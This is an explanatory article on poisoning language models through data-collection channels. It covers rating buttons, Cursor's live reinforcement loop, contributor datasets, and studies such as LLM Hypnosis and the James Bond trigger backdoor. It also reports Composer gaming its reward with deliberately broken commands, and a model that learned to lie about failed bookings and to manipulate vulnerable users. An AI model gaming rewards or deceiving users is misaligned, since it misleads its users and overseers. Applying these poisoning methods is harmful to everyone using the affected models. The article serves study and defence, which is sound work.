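# Poisoning language models through the channels that collect their training data

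## How outsiders' data gets into model training

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do assistants that help programmers write software. Developers train a model on examples rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Most of the examples come from people outside the company, including those who wrote web pages, users who typed questions and pressed rating buttons, contractors who wrote sample answers, and researchers who assembled datasets and gave them away.

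Anyone who can add to a model's training data has some chance of influencing the model. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The training pool is the stored data from which a developer draws examples to train or update a model. A collection endpoint is any interface through which outsiders' data enters the pool, such as a thumbs-up button, an upload form or a comment section that a web crawler reads.

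### The stages of training

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's completions are close to random. The training software adjusts the weights slightly so that plausible words such as "right" or "around" become more probable, and repeats this over millions of sentences. (The software works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.) After training, the model contains only the adjusted weights and the code, with no file of sentences from which someone could delete a bad one.

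Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and it uses text taken mostly from the web. OpenAI lists public web pages, forums, blogs and posts among its sources, and material from commercial partners. It leaves out sites it knows to be behind paywalls, and it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. xAI (2025) describes the pretraining of its chatbot Grok similarly. Some pretraining data also comes from existing datasets. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft says it uses "industry-standard machine learning datasets" besides web crawls, and that Meta says it gets datasets from research institutions and non-profit groups.

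A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training covers the later stages that turn it into a helpful assistant. In one stage, developers train the model on supervised examples, each a request paired with a good answer, which makes similar answers more likely. Hired trainers write many of these examples, and other models generate some. Users' conversations can also supply them. Human reviewers at Google read a subset of Gemini chats and suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve later answers, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

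In preference tuning, people only have to rate a response or pick the better of two. Training then makes the responses they preferred more likely and the others less likely. For example, Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* describes models that learn from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that earn higher rewards more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, or from live use, such as whether the programmer kept the code.

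Few products go through these stages from scratch. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, built its Composer 2 model. Cursor took an open model, Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on a code-heavy mix, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that works this way inherits the effects of training data it did not collect.

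### What poisoning is, and what it is not

Content injection means getting chosen text, claims or code into a training pool, or through the pool into a model's answers. For example, someone might plant an invented fact about a company that a chatbot later repeats. A backdoor is trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer normally until a request contains a certain phrase, and then produce gibberish. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the tests do not include the phrase.

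A privileged attacker, such as an employee or an intruder, can write or edit training records directly, while an unprivileged attacker has only the access that any user or web visitor has. Researchers call the share of the training data that is poisoned the poisoning rate. The rate depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. Ten long documents among a thousand short ones are about 1% of the documents but may be 10% of the tokens.

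Prompt injection is a different attack from data poisoning, although the two are often confused. Someone hides an instruction in an email or web page that a model will read while working for a user, and the model follows it. This doesn't change the model's weights, so conversations that don't include that page are unaffected. Tampering with documents that a model only looks up also leaves the weights unchanged. According to xAI, Grok no longer consults its pretraining data once it is trained, but it can search the web and public posts on X while it answers. A false claim on a web page can therefore reach Grok's answers through either live search or training. Correcting the page largely fixes the problem if the claim came through search, but if it came through training, the correction has no effect until xAI trains the model again.

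Poisoning changes a model's weights, which all its users share, so it can affect people who never saw the planted text and have no way of knowing it existed. With a backdoor, the behaviour appears only when an input contains the trigger. Poisoning is also hard to undo. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* explains that when a user withdraws permission, the company stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the chats remain in models it has already trained and in runs already under way. Similarly, if a developer finds a poisoned example after training, deleting it from the training data protects the next model but doesn't fix the one already in use.

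The idea of poisoning training data is older than language models. In the early 2000s, many people used Bayesian spam filters, which learn from sorted mail how strongly each word indicates spam. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on one such filter, POPFile. Random padding got only 0.04% of the modified messages through. The other attack used feedback about which messages had arrived, and after 10,000 messages to a single user it produced a short list of words that got spam past the filter. This second attack was closer to probing a trained filter than to corrupting its training.

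A technical report from the same year, by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University, fits the modern definition better. They added common English words to the spam used for training as well as testing. Precision, the share of messages flagged as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because the poisoned filter flagged more legitimate mail as spam.

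The best-known later case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is less clear. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to converse with the public, and withdrew it within a day after it posted racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. In some of the worst posts, Tay was only repeating what users had asked it to repeat, which requires no learning. Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability or publish how Tay learned, so it is not publicly known whether users' messages changed any weights, went into a store from which Tay drew replies, or did neither. The evidence supports the claim that strangers quickly got a public system to say what they wanted, but it does not establish that Tay was the first poisoned chatbot, as people often describe it.

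### What an outsider controls at each endpoint

Outsiders have much more power at some collection endpoints than at others. The table shows what a person with no special access can decide at each endpoint, and which stage of training typically uses the data.

| Collection endpoint | What the outsider controls | What the outsider does not control | Typical stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | The rating, and the user's side of the rated conversation | The wording of the response, except by steering it | Preference tuning |
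| Stored conversations | The text of requests, and often uploaded files | Which conversations the developer selects | Supervised examples, other post-training |
| Accepted or rejected code edits | The decision to accept, change or reject, and the surrounding code | How the developer converts the decision into a reward | Reinforcement learning, supervised examples |
| Hired or volunteer labellers | Labels, preferences and sometimes whole sample answers | Which tasks arrive, and how many colleagues label the same item | Supervised examples, preference tuning |
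| Voting sites, where visitors compare answers from two models | The question and the vote | Which models answer | Preference tuning, where developers reuse the votes |
| Crawled pages | All the text on one's own page, or a comment on someone else's | Whether the crawler visits and the filters keep the text | Pretraining |
| Uploaded datasets | Everything in the dataset: text, labels and any code | Whether a developer downloads it | Pretraining or post-training |

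Experiments have shown that ordinary users' ratings can be enough to change a model, although the rating button looks like the weakest of these channels because users only choose among words that the model wrote. Whoever creates an uploaded dataset controls every record in it, but the obstacle is getting anyone to use it.

Since 24 April 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, has trained models on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub says this data may include suggestions that the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of the repository, and thumbs up or down. GitHub does not train on code stored in a private repository, but it may train on code from that repository that Copilot processes while the owner is working. GitHub wants the data to improve its models. It had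 already trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that users then accepted more of the model's suggestions in several programming languages.

### Cursor's live loop

Most developers collect such data, store it, and train on it weeks or months later. Cursor has described a much faster process. Its simpler system, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with the Tab key or ignores it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported over 400 million requests a day and explained how Cursor turns acceptances and rejections into rewards.

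Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 25%. Training that raises the average reward therefore pushes the model to make likely suggestions and to hold back the rest. Cursor's real formula is more complicated and takes account of the size of a suggestion, among other things. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

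By the same arithmetic, a user who accepts a suggestion that deserved rejection raises its reward from −0.25 to 0.75 without writing any text. Among hundreds of millions of requests a day, one such decision has almost no effect. Finding out how many would matter requires an experiment, and Cursor has not published one.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, goes through a similar cycle, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out for version 1.5:

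1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, to its users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. A data pipeline gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and distils them into rewards.
3. The training software calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of those rewards, and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
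5. If the results are good, the company ships the checkpoint, and the next round of data comes from people using it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short because the method works best when the data comes from the same model being trained, and data from an older checkpoint makes errors more likely. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

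Some features of this design probably make poisoning harder, although Cursor adopted them for other reasons. Because the signal is noisy, training needs large batches, so each person's share of an update is small. The tests in step 4 should catch a model that has become worse in general, but they are much less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in circumstances they do not cover. The five-hour cycle also leaves little time for anyone to read the data.

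Jackson and colleagues describe no attack on the loop, but they report two accidents in which Composer learned behaviour Cursor did not want, even though users behaved normally. Both arose from the rules for turning behaviour into rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so training came to favour deliberately broken commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the fall in editing and changed the reward.

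### Which providers train on users' conversations

Chatbot companies usually train on conversations from consumer accounts. King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence on Amazon was thin because its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside the company's Nova chatbot. More recently, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported the same default at most major chatbots.

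According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. Google also turns on Gemini's Keep Activity setting by default for users aged 18 or over. Microsoft lets people with personal accounts opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes sharing as a choice that new users make at sign-up and that existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, but King and colleagues describe the same change as a move from asking permission to training by default.

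Meta gives users the least control over whether their data is used for training. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on adults' public posts and comments and on conversations with its Meta AI assistant. People in the EU can use a form to object to the use of their public data. The fact-checking outlet PolitiFact concluded in November 2025 that users could not otherwise opt out.

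| Service | How a user keeps conversations out of training |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls, or use Temporary Chat |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Refuse at sign-up or later in Privacy Settings, or use an incognito chat |
| Gemini (Google) | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Switch off training on conversation activity under Privacy; voice has its own switch |
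| Meta AI (Meta) | No general switch; the EU objection form covers public data |
| Grok (xAI) | Deselect "Improve the model" in Settings, or use Private Chat |
| GitHub Copilot (GitHub) | Opt out under Privacy in Settings |

Some of these controls have drawbacks or gaps. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a check of Google's help pages by the anoni.net community, found no way to keep a Gemini chat history while excluding it from training. People who use Grok without logging in cannot opt out in some regions outside the EU and UK. Business customers mostly do not need to opt out, because OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and xAI all exclude their data from training by default. The conversations used for training therefore come largely from consumer accounts, many of them free, which are also the easiest accounts for an unprivileged attacker to open.

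AI companies apply separate rules to conversations that users rate or send feedback on. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a thumbs up or down, even if the user has opted out. X may do the same for Grok on its platform. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects that person's last 24 hours of chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may store a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after separating it from the user's ID.

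That separation protects the user's privacy, but it probably also makes it harder to discover that a hundred suspicious ratings came from one person. A company's permission to train on rated conversations does not show how many of them it uses or how heavily it weighs them.

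## How ratings from ordinary users can change a model

Experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) suggest that user ratings may be riskier training data than many people in the field have assumed, at least for a small model. Ratings were treated as low-risk because users only rate text that the model wrote. The paper describes two assumptions behind this view, and its experiments put both in doubt. One is that the votes of a great many users should outweigh those of one malicious voter. The other is that preference tuning, which seemed to affect a model's tone and style more than its knowledge, would do little to change what the model knows.

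### From a vote to a change in the weights

In each rated exchange, the user writes a prompt *x*, the model samples a response *y*, and the user gives a rating *f*, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Sampling means picking each word at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The developer collects many of these triples, trains the model on them, deploys the new version and collects more.

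*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that suits ratings from ordinary users because it needs only a label of good or bad for each response. The leading methods until then needed comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which are scarcer and more expensive to collect.

Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the KTO loss is the average, over all rated exchanges, of

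1 − σ( *f* β [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*) ] ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives response *y* to prompt *x*. π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy saved before this training began.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) = log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] measures how far training has raised or lowered the response's probability. It is 0 at the start, about 0.69 if the probability has doubled, and about −0.69 if it has halved.
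- *z*₀(*x*) is the average of *r* over the responses that the current model would give to *x*. Statisticians call this the KL divergence. It is never negative, and it grows as the model drifts away from the reference.
- β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Hillel and colleagues used 0.1. With a larger β, the loss levels off after a smaller change in the model.
- σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

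The loss falls as *r* rises above *z*₀ when *f* is +1, and as *r* drops below *z*₀ when *f* is −1. If training made a liked response more likely by moving the whole model far from the reference, *z*₀ would also rise and cancel much of the gain, so the *z*₀ term discourages such crude changes.

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to some prompt, A and B, and gives each of them half of the time. A user sees A and clicks thumbs-up. Training has not yet moved the model, so *r* and *z*₀ are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If the probability of A were 60%, *r* would be log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182, *z*₀ would be 0.020, and the loss would be

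1 − σ(0.1 × [0.182 − 0.020]) = 0.496.

If the probability of A were 40%, the loss would be 0.506. The training software therefore adjusts the weights to make A more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on a setting called the learning rate. With a rate chosen to make the effect easy to see, one thumbs-up might take A from 50% to 52.5%, and a second might take it to 54.9%. A thumbs-down on B in place of the first thumbs-up would also have taken A to 52.5%, because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

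Votes have the most effect when the model is already fairly likely to give either response. If the model had already given A 99% of the time, the same thumbs-up would have raised that only to 99.002%. A response that the model almost never gives has more room to rise, but users rarely see it and so rarely get to vote for it.

A real model uses the same weights to produce all its responses, so a change that favours A after one prompt also shifts the responses to similar prompts. Developers depend on this, because otherwise each rating would improve the response to only one prompt. It also means that votes cast in a contrived conversation can affect the model's responses in ordinary conversations.

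KTO has some built-in tolerance for bad ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that an example loses nearly all its influence once *r* − *z*₀ is far from zero in either direction. A thumbs-up on a response that the model has already moved strongly against, which may well be a mistaken click, therefore has little effect. This gives little protection against planted votes at the start of training, when *r* is zero for every example. The paper also proves that when users disagree about two responses to the same prompt, KTO in its default setting favours the majority's choice, but an attacker's votes form the majority on any topic that nobody else asks about.

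Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, and minimise the average of

−log σ( β [ *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ] ).

The rejected response serves as the standard of comparison, as *z*₀ does in KTO. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two, it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. A site can collect such pairs by showing users two responses side by side, whereas a thumbs button does not naturally produce them.

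Some developers train a reward model to predict how people will rate a response, then use its predictions as the reward when training the chatbot with reinforcement learning, so a user's vote affects the chatbot only through what the reward model has learned from it.

### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has no privileged access and cannot write the model's responses, so they write prompts that lead the model to make a false claim on some tries and respond normally on others. They then upvote the false claim and downvote the normal response, which selectively reinforces outputs the model produced. The prompts also place the model near the 50% point of the worked example, where a vote has a large effect.

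Hillel and colleagues first checked that models would produce the false claims often enough. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 43% of responses, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% for Zephyr-7B, also an open model. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 200 (10%) were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses, and represented feedback from honest users. Training took less than an hour on a single high-end chip. They then asked the model about the planted material in ordinary wording, without using the attacker's prompts.

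The researchers planted three kinds of content: facts about animals that do not exist, false but plausible financial news about well-known companies and institutions, and a habit of writing code that switches off a standard security check on web connections. They tested for each with multiple-choice questions, where the model had to pick between the planted statement and a normal one. They also used open-ended questions, where the model answered freely and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the planted material appeared in the answer. People reviewed a large sample of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with every one in the sample.

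For comparison, the researchers also ran a privileged version of the attack.

| Planted content | Attacker's access | Picked in multiple choice | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Writes training records directly | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals | Prompts and votes only | 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes only | 81% | No clear effect |
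| Insecure code | Prompts and votes only | 53% | 60% |

Before training, Zephyr picked the invented-animal claims 5% of the time. The unprivileged attack has two figures because the researchers tried two versions. The version whose rated conversations looked more like the test questions reached 65%. For the financial news, the model started at 34%, probably because small models often guess when a question about markets is vague.

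The attacks hardly changed the model's general abilities, so a developer who checked only general test scores would not have noticed them. On TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard exam covering many subjects, the model's score fell from 63.2% to 62.9% after the privileged attack and stayed around 60% after the unprivileged one.

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data in the financial-news test. The effect was already statistically significant with 100 poisoned examples. When they added 10,000 ordinary examples, about a hundred for each poisoned one, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all shifting the weights in the same direction, while the ordinary examples are about other things and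 don't reverse the shift. This fits the theorem about majorities, since honest users' ratings of recipes and essays have no bearing on whether a stock index fell.

### Limits of the experiment

A two-option multiple-choice test makes the effect look larger than most users would find it. Random guessing would pick the planted statement half of the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% means that Zephyr went from reliably rejecting the invented animals to choosing at about the rate of chance. This is a real change in the model, but it falls well short of consistently accepting the planted statements. The 53% for insecure code is also close to chance.

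The results for false facts were much weaker on open questions, which are mostly what chatbot users ask. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples and poisoning rates of up to 40%, Hillel and colleagues found that the model answered open questions about the invented animals and the financial news as it would have before. Planted content appeared, in 16% of answers, only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and a real attacker is unlikely to supply half of a provider's ratings. Their poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives open-ended figures of 11% for invented animals and 8% for fake news at large data volumes.

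Insecure code is the exception and the most worrying result in the paper. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the vulnerable pattern in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. Zephyr had surely seen plenty of code with the security check switched off, so the votes only had to make that pattern more common. If this is right, ratings are more dangerous for reinforcing bad behaviour that a model has already learned than for teaching it invented facts.

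The training method also matters. In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers repeated the invented-animals experiment with DPO. The figure for multiple choice was 11%, far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced, though the wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. In open-ended answers the rate was only 5%, but KTO had shown no clear effect there with the same amount of data. The researchers describe the effects of DPO and KTO as comparable, which the multiple-choice results do not really support.

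Independent evidence suggests that DPO passes on poisoned preferences only weakly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports training models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured responses with a negative view of AI whenever a prompt touched on that subject. The models learned to rank the planted response above the other in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to the responses they wrote to new prompts. A likely reason is that DPO rewards only the gap between two responses, so a model can learn to rank the planted response higher without becoming very likely to write it. This attacker was also stronger than a user with a rating button, because the attacker chose the text of both responses in each poisoned pair.

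The simulation favored the attacker in other ways. UltraFeedback's ratings come from a model, so the "honest users" were not people, and none of them voted against the planted claims. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prepared sentences, whereas Zephyr sometimes added other text around the false claim. The researchers did not screen the data before training, and the 200 poisoned examples were very similar. If they had all come from one account, a provider that looked for repetition or limited each user's contributions would have had a good chance of stopping them. An attacker could spread the votes over many accounts, which is harder to do and harder to detect.

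It is also not publicly known whether the same number of votes would work on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues showed that votes alone can plant specific behaviour in a small, unprotected model. They cross-checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about as small as Zephyr, but commercial chatbots are far larger and go through many more stages of training. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders could not test, and they contacted the major providers about the problem.

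### Ratings that changed commercial chatbots

Ordinary users' ratings can noticeably change a commercial chatbot, and have done so without any attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, with answers geared to pleasing users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

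OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

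The results of OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users had a weakness because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just trained the model to maximise. If ratings reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. A group of malicious voters could also distort the training data and, if they kept voting, the trial.

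The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics are good.

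OpenAI thinks thumbs-up ratings may have helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, but that the update's changes to how the model used memory and fresher data may have contributed too. It has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, though people often cite this episode as proof that they were the cause.

Meta published such a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a response. Meta trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would receive a heart. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Meta assigned real users to the versions at random and collected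 at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, but they also started saying goodbye, because users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and Meta's helpfulness score fell by 4% in one version and 16% in the other.

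This is the best public evidence that feedback from real users can change a large commercial model. The three versions were otherwise identical, so the hearts must have caused the difference. It also shows that a model can learn something users didn't mean to teach it. Users sent hearts to thank the chatbot for a nice conversation, but training on them taught the model to end conversations early.

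Meta's handling of the data affects how much influence one malicious voter could have. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, too few for the reward model to learn from easily, so Han and colleagues increased the share of hearts in its training data to 10%. This gave each heart roughly a hundred times its natural weight, regardless of who clicked it. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly recommend counting each good rating 10 to 15 times as much when good ratings are ten times rarer than bad ones. These corrections make sense for honest data, but they also mean that an attacker competes only with the few users who react, not with everyone who uses the product.

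Meta's training set still contained about 100,000 hearts, so 200 planted ones would have been 0.2% of them. *LLM Hypnosis* found that dilution hardly helps, which suggests that even this share might matter, but Hillel and colleagues tested only up to 10,000 ordinary examples, and without a reward model between the ratings and the model. Han and colleagues knew that some of the feedback was adversarial and kept it in. They had tried filtering out data that penalised the model for refusing unsafe requests, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

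### Models that learned whom to manipulate

In both cases the model changed for everyone, so the company could see the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied whether ratings from a few users could produce bad behaviour that only those users would see.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, who then rated it. The researchers kept the conversations with the best and worst ratings as good and bad examples, and used KTO to train the model on them. Cursor runs a similar cycle with real users every few hours to train its coding model.

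The conversations covered four situations. In one, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and only the model could see the error message. Users gave bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the model well if it encouraged them. The other two involved users who were unsure about a risky choice and users who wanted support for their political views. Before training, the model behaved acceptably in nearly all of these situations, with some lapses when users were unsure about a risky choice. Within a few rounds of training, it was lying to users and encouraging harm.

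At first every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded such behaviour. That is unrealistic, particularly for people who talk about their personal problems, since many of them would value honest advice. So Williams and colleagues repeated the personal-problems experiment with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model also received notes about each user's history and character. It learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and reasonable advice to everyone else.

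In one pair of test conversations, a chef wrote that he had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife, and that he wanted to control his temper. When the notes described him as independent, the model encouraged him to look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his wife and staff and advised him to assert his dominance.

This resembles a backdoor, as Williams and colleagues point out. Signs that the user will reward harmful behaviour act as the trigger, although no attacker planted it. Random variation in the model's responses produced enough examples of the behaviour for training to reinforce, because they received high ratings. A group of people who deliberately gave misleading ratings in one recognisable kind of conversation might have the same effect, and Williams and colleagues list malicious feedback among the reasons why real ratings could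 be exploitable.

The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to each round made little difference to the model's behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking situation the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of making the booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

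These results come from a simulation that made this behaviour easy to learn, because other language models played the users, with instructions to reward bad behaviour, and the notes made the vulnerable users easy to recognise. In follow-up tests where half of the users were vulnerable, the model could also learn to recognise them from much subtler cues, such as small differences in their first message, though less reliably in some tests. Real users are more varied and their ratings are noisier, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of how many people it would take to cause this in a commercial product.

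The study's findings about testing are probably the most useful to developers. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and the one that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from it. Safety examples improved the scores but barely changed how the model treated vulnerable users. Language models used as judges could recognise the more blatant harm, but only when they read responses to the kinds of conversation used in training. Outside evaluators usually don't have those conversations, so the developer has to run this check.

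## Poisoned prompts, examples and preference labels from contributors

Unlike people who can only rate what a model has already written, some contributors write part of the training data themselves, as prompts, sample answers or whole datasets. In one recent experiment, altering ten records in a set of a thousand was enough to change what a model recommended.

### Sample answers and reasoning traces

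Many post-training datasets combine smaller ones from different people. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, is a public collection of language tasks with written instructions and sample answers, and its organisers encourage anyone to submit more. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested what a malicious contributor could achieve. They trained T5, an open language model, on about 500 examples from each of ten tasks that involve judging a text, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or a comment is abusive. They added 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, across five of the tasks. Each was an unfavourable text that mentioned James Bond and was labelled favourable.

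They then tested the model on 13 other tasks, using unfavourable texts that mentioned James Bond. The version with 3 billion parameters judged 92.8% of these texts favourable, although nobody had planted poisoned examples in those tasks. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not suffer. Developers train a model on many tasks so that it will apply what it learns to new ones, and this model did the same with what it had learned from the poisoned examples.

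A reviewer who read those examples would notice that the labels were wrong. Wan and colleagues therefore tried again with correctly labelled examples, which even a check of every label would not catch. They selected these examples for their likely influence on training. A hundred of them led the model to misjudge 55.6% of the test texts, and 400 raised that to 77.6%.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make models fail at any task, from translation to summarising, whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked much better when the poisoned examples covered many tasks. When the researchers spread 756 poisoned examples over 36 tasks, the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 43 to 46 points. When they put the same number in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost.

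Early in training, poisoned examples are harder for a model to learn than most others, so Wan and colleagues tried removing them by deleting the hardest examples. Using a model that had gone through the data twice, they deleted the hardest 6.3% of the training set. This removed half of the poisoned examples and cut the error rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. With a model that had gone through the data six times, they would have had to delete 53.2% of the training set, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too.

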